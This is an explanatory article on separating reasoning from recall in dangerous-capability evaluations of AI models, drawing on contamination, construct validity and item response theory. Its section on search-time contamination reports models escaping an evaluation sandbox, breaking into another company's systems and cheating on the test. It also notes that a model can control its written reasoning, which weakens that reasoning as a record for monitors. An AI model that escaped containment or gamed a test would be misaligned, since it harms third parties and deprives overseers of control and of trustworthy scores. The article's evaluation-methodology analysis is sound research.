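# Telling novel reasoning apart from recall when assessing dangerous AI capabilities

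## Why assessors ask whether a model reasons or recalls

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause severe harm, whatever the model would do in ordinary use. AI companies and outside assessors run these tests mainly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and companies use the results when deciding whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Many of the tests are sets of questions or tasks with known solutions, which a model can either work out or reproduce from its training data. The score is the same either way, but working out an answer and recalling one support different conclusions about what the model could do for someone with a problem that has no published solution.

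### Training, benchmarks and evaluations

A large language model is a computer program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The finished model keeps only the weights, not a library of documents, and the weights preserve the training text very unevenly. The model may reproduce a passage word for word if it appeared thousands of times, while a page that appeared once may only slightly affect how the model handles its subject. In post-training, the developer shapes the text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers.

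Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes the training data in general terms as public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text written by other models. The exact mix is proprietary. The training data includes nothing published after June 2026, the model's training cutoff. Any test that circulated openly before then could be in the training data, and outsiders cannot check directly.

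A model's parametric knowledge is what it knows from training alone ("parameters" is another word for weights). Some evaluations give the model search and other research tools, so their scores may reflect more than parametric knowledge.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare one model with another or with human experts. MMLU, for instance, contains multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K contains school-level mathematics word problems. Companies usually report the share of correct answers, even for benchmarks they present as tests of reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) criticises this practice because the share of correct answers reveals little about how a model reached them.

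Dangerous-capability evaluations often look like benchmarks but have a different purpose. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an actor on a ladder below a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible. The rungs are the expertise, money, materials and equipment the actor already has, and a model matters to the extent that it adds missing rungs. The primer considers a skill dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An evaluator therefore has to name the outcome and the actor, identify the bottleneck the model removes, and compare the result with what the actor could have done using existing tools.

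A score alone shows little about whether a model is reasoning or recalling. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images about laboratory virology, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while the experts who set the human baseline averaged 0.221. The model may be able to diagnose kinds of experimental failure that nobody has described, or it may have absorbed enough papers and manuals, or the test itself, to match familiar faults with familiar remedies. Either ability might help a novice with a common problem, but a team attempting something new would need a model that can diagnose unfamiliar failures.

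### Recall, comprehension and reasoning

Recall is producing an answer by retrieving something stored from training. Nwadike and colleagues call it memorization and associate it with near-exact reproduction of a token sequence the model has seen, which usually fails if the wording changes more than slightly. They use "comprehension" for looser, learned associations between facts and phrases that tend to occur together. These associations survive a paraphrase, but the model does not work through steps from the question to the answer. Reasoning is reaching an answer through intermediate steps that the model had not stored as a ready solution.

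Suppose a model is asked which weekday comes 100 days after a Tuesday, and it correctly answers Thursday. It might be recalling the answer because this exact puzzle and its solution appeared in its training data. It might have learned from many differently worded texts that 100 days moves the weekday forward by two, and used that association without calculating anything, which would be comprehension. Or it might have reasoned that 14 weeks make 98 days, leaving two days to count from Tuesday. If the question starts from a Friday instead, the memorized puzzle no longer helps, but the association still does. If the question asks about 7,318 days, the model will probably have to divide.

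Nwadike and colleagues give reasoning a formal shape by treating it as a search. It starts from an input *x* and passes through a series of states:

*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), …, *s*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁)

The search stops at the smallest *k* for which a check, *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ), equals 1, meaning that the goal is reached. To qualify, the choice of each operation *f* must depend on the state just reached, and the number of steps must depend on the problem. Tracing a fault in an engine qualifies, but following a recipe does not, because it takes many steps but no search.

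This definition is relevant to how language models compute. To produce each token, a standard model passes its input once through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot keep computing until it solves a hard problem. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit because each written step becomes input for the next. Theorists have shown that, under idealised conditions, a transformer (the usual design of a language model) that can write *t* steps can simulate any *t*-step computation on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge the written steps as well as the answer.

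A model's written steps are useful but inconclusive evidence of whether it reasoned or recalled. A model can recite a memorized solution line by line, and the text will look like reasoning. It may also complete a short chain of reasoning within a single pass, without writing any steps, so a bare answer does not prove recall. Anthropic counts Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its extended thinking, the text a model writes before it answers. This control makes the text a less dependable record of how the model reached its answer.

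Questions also can't be sorted into the three categories once and for all, because whether a question tests reasoning depends on the model as much as on the question. Some questions do have only one natural route to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite an MMLU item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Even a human reader could not derive the term "appeal to ignorance" from the question without having met it before. Their example of reasoning comes from LogiQA, a benchmark of logic puzzles. A study finds that a special programme for children aged three to five improves their chances at school, someone proposes a similar programme for all children, and the reader has to find the flaw. In their view, neither memorization nor association alone could answer it, but that is true only of a model that has not seen the item. A model that had the question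 and its answer key in its training data could simply recall the answer. Two models with the same score may therefore have got there differently, one by reasoning and the other by recall.

### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data, can turn a test of reasoning into a test of recall. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this from what they call task contamination, in which the model has practised heavily on problems of the same type. In their example, a model that has seen three school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K may have to reason its way through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve a new one by something like muscle memory.

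An assessor can replace leaked questions. Heavy practice on similar questions is harder to deal with, and it is not obviously a defect in the evidence. Much human expertise also comes from practice, as when an experienced technician recognises a common fault at a glance without having to deduce it. A score that comes from practice is therefore fair evidence of whether a model could do a technician's job on common faults, but it is a poor guide to how the model would cope with an uncommon one.

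Models with access to tools can also find a test's answers online, or elsewhere outside the task, while taking it, which is called search-time contamination. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an extreme case. Models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where, by CSIS's account, they obtained information that helped them cheat. Their score was no longer a valid measure of the skills the tasks were meant to test. But the break-in exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, and was better evidence of offensive skill than passing the evaluation honestly would have been.

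### Three kinds of novelty

If recall means retrieving what a model already contains, a test of reasoning needs something new, and "new" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

A problem may be a new instance of a known type, such as finding the weekday 7,318 days from now. Another example is diagnosing a machine with a combination of symptoms that no manual lists, although every manual explains how to look for the cause. A method may be new even if the result is old, as when a mathematician finds a new proof of a known theorem. A routine method may also produce a new result, meaning a fact or object that nobody had before.

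Biology has recent examples of new results produced by familiar methods. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, describes how ESM3, an AI model of proteins, generated a working green fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known one. The molecule was new but had a known function, and earlier protein models had already produced working proteins far from natural ones. Researchers have since used models of DNA to generate whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and recovered 16 viable ones. A later analysis of one of these models found that its viable genomes were evolutionarily close to known sequences. These are specialised systems, but what they show about novelty also applies to chatbots. Chan and colleagues stress that optimising an existing sequence,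 designing a protein, writing a genome and building a viable organism are separate achievements, and that a novel sequence is not dangerous just because it is novel. As of their review, no published study had shown AI designing a novel human pathogen from end to end with experimental confirmation.

A benchmark of unpublished problems tests only whether a model can solve new instances if each problem is of a type that textbooks cover. A model that does well on it is not reciting answers, but the benchmark doesn't show whether the model could find a method or result that experts lack.

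Much of what people want from a model is new in a still weaker sense, because it combines things that are already known. Suppose someone wants to bake a gluten-free cake at 3,000 metres. Cookbooks cover gluten-free baking and baking at altitude, but perhaps no recipe in the training data covers both. Retrieving the two sets of advice is recall. Recognising that both are relevant, noticing that both change the amount of liquid, and adjusting for the clash is a small search of the kind Nwadike and colleagues describe. Recombination therefore falls between recall and reasoning, and where it falls varies from case to case. If the pieces fit together unchanged, the model has done little more than recall twice, but if there are many candidate pieces and they interfere with one another, most of the work is in choosing and adjusting them.

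Anthropic has its expert testers rate a model's uplift, meaning how much it helps them, on a similar scale from 0 to 4. A 0 means no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. A 1 is a rudimentary synthesis of the published record, about what a junior specialist could offer. A 2 is specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. A 3 is help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 requires rare insights that few experts could provide. The scale grades how useful and how rare the help is, regardless of its origin. Recombination seems to belong around 1 and 2, but an expert might give a 4 to a model that accurately recalled an obscure paper the expert had never come across.

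### Known and novel weapons

How much it matters whether a model reasons or recalls depends on the threat. If somebody has already made a weapon, parts of the solution may be published, and accurate recall alone can be dangerous. A person who lacks a piece of information gains as much from a model that retrieves it as from one that works it out.

A serious reservation is that much of what a model can recall was already available somewhere, and a determined person might have found it without AI. This is why CSIS asks for a comparison with existing tools and why Anthropic's scale has a zero point. But a model may still add something to public information, because it gathers scattered material, explains it at the reader's level and answers follow-up questions.

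Known weapons also require more than recall. Chan and colleagues distinguish access to information from operational skill, and they regard limited tacit knowledge (know-how that people acquire by practice and seldom write down) as a significant remaining barrier for non-experts. When a documented procedure fails, the failure may not match any stored text, and a model that could only recite would then be least useful.

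A model's training data may contain relevant methods and designs for similar weapons, but it does not contain the finished design for a novel weapon. A model that can only recall could at best give a team the existing literature. An assessor therefore needs evidence that the model can reason, and that evidence must go beyond success on new instances of old problems.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, reflects this difference by setting separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons. The company's system cards label these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", for example undergraduate degrees in science or engineering, to create or obtain and deploy weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".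 A model could meet this threshold through recall alone if its recall were good enough, because the wording doesn't specify how the model must produce its help.

A model meets CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts whose scarcity is, at present, what mainly holds back the development of novel weapons capable of catastrophic harm. The policy spells this out as a comparison. With the model, a well-resourced team could carry the work all the way from design to deployment, where it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes pin down most of the terms:

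- The harm in question is comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.
- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- The "small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds.
- "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Recall seems unlikely to meet this threshold, because such specialists are valuable largely for their judgement about cases that no document covers.

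Anthropic (2026) logged the revision to the CB-2 wording on May 26, 2026, saying it would "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it among the changes since the previous report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the earlier version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. The article also reports that Anthropic now accepts that its models may give the relevant actors significant uplift, but holds that they do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, a good literature review or a useful recombination of known material might have counted toward meeting the threshold. The new wording requires the equivalent of a rare specialist's whole contribution, so the assessment now depends much more on whether a model can produce what is not in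 its training data.

In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called AI substituting for scarce experts a reasonable primary scenario, but worried about looking only at that one. He also doubted the division between known and novel weapons. As he describes it, Anthropic presumes that AI changes little for well-resourced groups that want a known weapon, because they could already make one. He replied that making the task much easier would still matter. His objection has force because the two thresholds differ in both the weapon's novelty and the resources of the people who want it, so a well-funded team seeking a known weapon fits neither well.

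In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examined the then-current versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's framework. They found that all three companies relied, explicitly or implicitly, on a safety buffer, meaning that they expected weaker, precursor capabilities to show up in tests before the dangerous ones arrived. They objected that the precursors might appear no earlier than the dangerous capabilities. Recall weakens the expectation further, because if a model's score on a precursor test comes from stored answers, a rise in that score doesn't show how near the model is to novel work.

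### Two ways to misread a score

An assessor who mistakes recall for general skill overstates the risk, especially the risk from novel weapons, because the model's success on familiar problems makes it look capable of solving new ones. Safeguards based on an inflated estimate get in the way of legitimate research, and repeated false alarms would make the next alarm easier to ignore.

Success seems like firm evidence because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, evaluations give lower bounds. When a system completes a task, evaluators know for certain that it can do at least that much. Contamination does not refute this, but a correct answer to a leaked question establishes only that the model can answer that question. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that real tasks do not come from standardised test sets. Inferring a wider ability from a score requires separate evidence, which test theorists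 discuss under the name of construct validity.

The opposite mistake, dismissing a high score as "only memorization", understates the risk. If the concern is a known weapon, memorized material may be all a user needs. Even if the concern is novelty, evidence that a model saw a question doesn't show that it couldn't have solved it. Similarly, a student who saw the exam paper in advance may also know the subject, but the examiner can't tell from the score.

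A poor result on an altered or unfamiliar question is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems, because performance depends on how evaluators set up the model. Barnett and Thiergart give an older example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another team then built different supporting software around the model without changing its weights, and the model exploited 71% of those flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. An evaluator who had concluded from the 5% result that the model could only repeat familiar examples would have been wrong.

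These mistakes matter more for CB-2 than for CB-1. Anthropic admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether its recent models have the CB-1 capability, but it treats them as having it, so whether they recall or reason changes little. It judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, citing weaknesses that include "weak novel ideation" and poor strategic judgment. That conclusion depends on what the model cannot work out for itself. Anthropic is somewhat uncertain about it, and has kept Mythos 5.1 under the expanded restrictions on dual-use biology research that it had placed on the model's predecessor.

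## How test theory links a score to a capability

Psychologists cannot observe a person's reasoning ability directly, so they infer it from answers to puzzles. The inference may be wrong if the person has already practised those puzzles. Since the 1950s, psychologists and educational researchers have developed a theory of when such inferences hold, and AI researchers have recently begun to use it.

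Test theory centers on the construct, the unobservable capability that a test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. For example, a hypothetical test of laboratory troubleshooting has 100 questions, each of which describes an ordinary experiment that went wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The construct is the ability to diagnose failed experiments, including ones that fail in unfamiliar ways.

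### How a test can miss its construct

Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores caused by something other than the construct. One model may beat another on the troubleshooting test because it follows the answer format more reliably, or because the questions were in its training data. Irrelevant factors can also lower a score, as when a model could identify the cause of a failure but refuses to discuss it.

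Construct under-representation means the test leaves out part of the construct. If all 100 questions concern faults that manuals describe, the test omits unfamiliar faults. Removing leaked questions would not fix this, because the remaining questions would still cover only familiar faults.

To find out whether a test has these defects, researchers compare its scores with scores on other tests. A strong correlation with other measures of the same construct is called convergent evidence, and a weaker correlation with measures of different constructs is called discriminant evidence. Models that do well on the troubleshooting test should also do well on troubleshooting questions that another team wrote independently, and their troubleshooting scores should correlate less with their scores on a history quiz. If the history quiz predicts the troubleshooting scores as well as the other team's questions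 do, both tests may be measuring a general tendency to do well on benchmarks. Convergent evidence can also be misleading. If both sets of troubleshooting questions leaked into the same models' training data, the scores would agree because those models had seen the questions, not because they were good at troubleshooting.

### Four accounts of validity

Theorists disagree about what makes a test valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the main positions and asks which suits language models.

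Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955 using the idea of a nomological network, a set of predicted relations among constructs and observable results. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from these relations. A theory of reasoning might predict that good reasoners continue number sequences well, tend to have good working memory, and are no more emotionally intelligent than other people. Researchers then check whether test scores follow these predictions. If enough of the predictions hold, they can interpret the test as a measure of reasoning.

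In 1989 Samuel Messick moved the emphasis from the construct to the conclusions people draw from a score. He held that construct validity "undergirds all score-based interpretations". In his unified view, one overall judgement covers all the considerations that bear on a score's meaning and use, including background assumptions, related evidence and the ethical consequences of acting on the score.

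Michael Kane later refined Messick's approach. For Kane, validating a test means setting out the chain of inferences from the score to its interpretation and use, then checking the assumptions behind each inference. Freiesleben classes both Messick and Kane as inferentialists because they ask whether the evidence warrants a conclusion and leave open whether the construct really exists.

In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a much stricter account, in which a test validly measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. For the troubleshooting test to be valid in this sense, something inside the models would have to amount to diagnostic ability and produce the correct answers.

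### From a test score to a release decision

Kane's approach helps show where recall weakens the argument from a test score to a decision. Suppose a model answers 80 of the 100 troubleshooting questions correctly, and an assessor wants to use that result in a decision about release. Test theorists commonly divide such an argument into four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

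Scoring converts the model's answers into the figure of 80. It requires a correct answer key and consistent marking. Recall does not undermine this step, because a recalled answer can be just as correct as one the model worked out.

Generalization is the step from the model's 80% score on these 100 questions to its success rate on all the similar questions the test could have included. If the 100 are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points, so the model's success rate on the whole range is probably between 72% and 88%. But suppose that 40 of the questions had leaked and the model recalled their answers. It then got 40 of the other 60 right, which is 67%. If all 100 had leaked, the score would be almost no evidence of how well the model would do on other questions. Recall of leaked answers therefore invalidates the generalization step, and the margin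 of error doesn't reflect this because it allows only for chance in the choice of questions.

Extrapolation is the inference from written answers to performance in a real laboratory, where nobody supplies a tidy description of the failure and the person asking for help may leave out the key detail. Recall can also undermine this inference, even if no test question has leaked. A model trained on hundreds of manuals may recognise most common faults. Its 80% score would then generalise well to further questions about common faults, and might carry over to a laboratory where such faults are the usual problem. But the score would be poor evidence of how well the model could help a project whose failures nobody has described. Trials that measure what people achieve with a model test this inference more directly.

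The decision depends on which threat the assessor is concerned about. Broad recall of common faults might be enough to meet Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, but CB-2 concerns novel weapons, so the assessor needs an argument that the model's performance extends to unfamiliar faults. The same 80% score may therefore justify precautions under CB-1 without settling whether the model meets CB-2.

### Fitting the claim to the evidence

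Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, turn this way of thinking into a procedure for AI evaluations. They begin with the claim someone wants to make and ask whether it concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, which an evaluator can measure only through indirect indicators. They then ask whether the claim goes beyond what was measured, and whether the argument relies on a construct to reach its conclusion.

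Their main example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They think it is reasonable to infer that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra. The claim that it has reached expert-level human mathematical reasoning is much weaker, in their view, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and olympiad results reveal little about these. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

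Salaudeen and colleagues sort that evidence under five headings:

- Content validity concerns whether the test covers all the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity concerns whether scores agree with an accepted standard or predict later outcomes.
- Construct validity, which they use in a narrower sense than Messick's, concerns whether the test captures the intended construct and only that.
- External validity concerns whether results hold in other settings and formats.
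- Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the test.

Assessors who start from the claim they want to support can still use a flawed test. Olympiad scores that cannot establish general reasoning may still support a narrower claim. Similarly, an assessor who cannot show that the troubleshooting test measures diagnostic reasoning could still report that the model gives correct advice on common, documented faults. That finding is useful for judging help with known weapons, provided nobody later cites it as evidence about novel ones. Stretching a result in this way can have legal effects. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying a model as posing systemic risk, which brings its developer further obligations.

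### What 445 benchmarks had in common

Benchmark designers seldom supply all of this evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They narrowed 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 by using GPT-4o mini to screen out clearly unsuitable ones. Twenty-nine experts selected the final 445 from these and answered a fixed set of questions about each. A second expert repeated the work for 46 articles, and agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so small differences between the review's percentages deserve little weight.

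Reasoning was among the most common subjects, covered by 18.5% of the benchmarks. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. All the questions came from readily available datasets in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some did in another 27.0%. Reusing material from existing benchmarks, as 42.6% did, makes contamination more likely. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, and 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

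Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, including what it excludes.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some questions private.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
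8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

The first of these recommendations applies directly to recall. Where there is no agreed definition of reasoning, Bean and colleagues suggest defining what it excludes, such as repeating memorised answers. They also apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They find it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, although contamination has probably contributed to higher scores over time. They are more cautious about extending the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

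The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024. It leaves out many tests that companies released without peer review, as well as those published in specialist venues. Its percentages may not apply to dangerous-capability evaluations, because many of them come from these sources.

### The case for networks and for the alternatives

Freiesleben thinks benchmark designers should first say what they mean by a capability, and he recommends Cronbach and Meehl's network account for this. He objects to the causal account because it is hard to say what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study models' internals have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but have not shown a robust link between internal structures and anything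 as broad as reasoning. He objects to the inferential account because it focuses on what people may conclude from a score and offers little help in defining the construct. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a supporting network.

Freiesleben wants researchers to first draw up a network for the capability, starting from an established theory of human abilities. They would then build tests for the narrow tasks in it, such as continuing sequences or completing syllogisms, and combine the results into a score for reasoning. Next they would check whether the scores of many models show the predicted correlations. If they do not, the tests or the theory could be at fault, and there is no rule for deciding which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because the methods for designing them are still immature, but he concedes that a theory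 of human abilities may need revision before it fits language models.

The causal account is more useful for telling reasoning from recall than Freiesleben allows, because which process produced the answers is a causal question. If a group of models had memorized answers to every test in the network, with larger models memorizing more, their scores could show all the predicted correlations without any reasoning. Borsboom and colleagues make the general point that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. That is a fair reply, but meeting a necessary condition does not rule out recall.

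The inferential account is also especially relevant here because dangerous-capability evaluations exist to inform decisions. Freiesleben accepts that the network account would benefit from inferential ideas when the focus is on the legal and ethical implications of scores, as it already is in these evaluations. In practice, an assessor can combine the accounts by using a network to define diagnostic reasoning, following Kane's chain to check whether the score justifies the decision, and looking for causal evidence where the chain depends on how the model reached its answers.

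### Estimating ability from a pattern of answers

Checking a network requires estimates of ability, and a percentage score is a crude one because it depends on how hard the questions happen to be. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychological testing, estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. A common version gives the probability *P* of a correct answer as

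*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of success, *P*, is 0.5. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply *P* rises as ability passes difficulty.

On a question with discrimination *a* = 1.5 and difficulty *b* = 1, a model with ability 0 has a 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or about 18%, chance of answering correctly. A model with ability 1 has a 50% chance, and one with ability 2 has about an 82% chance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses a fuller version of this formula that includes a term for guessing. With four answer options, guessing alone gives a 25% chance, which raises the weakest model's chance from 18% to about 39%.

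The formula also shows how recall can look like ability. Suppose the question has leaked to the model with ability 0, so that for this model alone its difficulty falls from 1 to −1. The chance of success becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%, the same as for a model with ability 2 that has never seen the question. If every question leaked in this way, an analyst would estimate the model's ability as 2 and could not detect the error from its answers. A partial leak would be easier to spot, because the model would get hard leaked questions right and miss easier ones. That pattern would only be a reason to investigate, since language models often have uneven skills for other reasons.

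### Looking for the capabilities behind many scores

Item response theory in this simple form assumes one ability per test. Latent factor models allow several, and try to recover them from the correlations among many tests. Kearns writes the basic model as

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

where *x* is the list of one model's scores, *f* the list of its hidden capabilities, or factors, and *e* the error particular to each test. The table of numbers *L*, known as loadings, gives the strength with which each capability affects each score. If two tests measure reasoning, both should have large loadings on the same factor, and a history quiz should have a small one.

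This analysis is harder to interpret for language models than for people because models' scores on most tests rise with the number of parameters (weights), the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. A factor that seems to represent a general capability may therefore reflect little more than size.

Kearns's structured capabilities model tries to deal with this by making size an input. If *n* is the number of parameters, each capability takes the form

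*f* = *w* log *n* + *ε*

where *w* is how much that capability grows with size and *ε* is whatever size does not explain. Capabilities then affect scores as before, with a separate error for each test. Kearns also replaces the usual straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-shaped one like the item response curve, since scores cannot rise above 100%.

Kearns fitted the structured model to the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared and rose with model size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size. His own comparisons make that doubtful. A version with the S-shaped curve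 but without model size split the variance in almost the same way (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of curve seems to account for most of the difference from the ordinary model.

The other results are also mixed. Adding size improved two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of absolute fit. When Kearns used the model to predict scores on tasks he had held back, its average error was 1.156, against 1.473 for the main rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). The data are dated too, because the leaderboard that supplied them closed in March 2025, when its organisers judged that its tests no longer measured the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models.

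The larger difficulty in identifying recall is that bigger models usually store more facts and more exact text, and often reason better too. If a capability grows with model size, that alone does not show whether the model is recalling more, reasoning better or both.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychologists have long made a distinction similar to the one between reasoning and stored knowledge. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying much on earlier learning, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. Completing an unfamiliar pattern of shapes draws mainly on fluid intelligence, while a vocabulary test draws mainly on crystallized intelligence. The two are correlated, but fluid ability tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge keep growing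 for decades.

Crystallized intelligence is broader than recall, since it includes practised methods as well as stored answers. For example, a technician uses crystallized intelligence to spot common faults, even in an unfamiliar machine. Fluid intelligence is narrower than expert reasoning, which usually also draws on a great deal of knowledge.

The division survives in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Freiesleben uses this theory as his example of a starting network. Attempts to find its structure in language models have gone badly so far. As Kearns recounts, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac selected 591 models in 2024 and tried to fit separate factors for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific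 knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a second factor that mixed reading and writing with domain knowledge. A smaller analysis in 2023, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, had separated reasoning from a factor they called comprehension, which covered tests of domain knowledge. But it used only 29 models, its factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, and the two factors had a correlation of 0.51.

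Those studies concern models that are now old, but newer evidence points the same way. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was designed to measure and compared how they ranked the models. Rankings on knowledge benchmarks often agreed with rankings on reasoning benchmarks as closely as rankings on different reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other.

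The team then applied item response theory to individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether a statistical model with one shared ability or one with a separate ability for each benchmark better predicted held-out answers. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Using separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other tested reasoning. The gain was larger, 0.016, for two reasoning benchmarks.

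The method can detect a clear difference between abilities. For benchmarks of refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones), treating these as separate abilities raised the accuracy by 0.062. The results also held when Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. The study shows that a model's rank on existing reasoning benchmarks adds little evidence beyond its rank on knowledge benchmarks. It does not show that knowledge and reasoning are the same thing in a language model, mainly because Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise all capability scores together and hide smaller differences.

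Test format also affected scores. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. This is construct-irrelevant variance, so two multiple-choice tests may seem to measure the same thing partly because both are multiple-choice.

### Rating the demands of each question

When a benchmark mixes knowledge with reasoning, evaluators can analyse its questions individually. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. Logical and quantitative reasoning have one scale each, and knowledge has five, for the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and for everyday life. A puzzle about which conclusions follow from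 several statements of the form "all A are B" might rate 4 for logical reasoning, while a question about an obscure chemical property could rate high for natural science and low for logic.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with levels that five people had agreed on. Many benchmarks required abilities beyond those they were labelled as measuring. For example, a set of civil service examination questions that supposedly measured logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales.

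Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. Unlike a percentage score, this number should not fall just because someone adds harder questions to the test.

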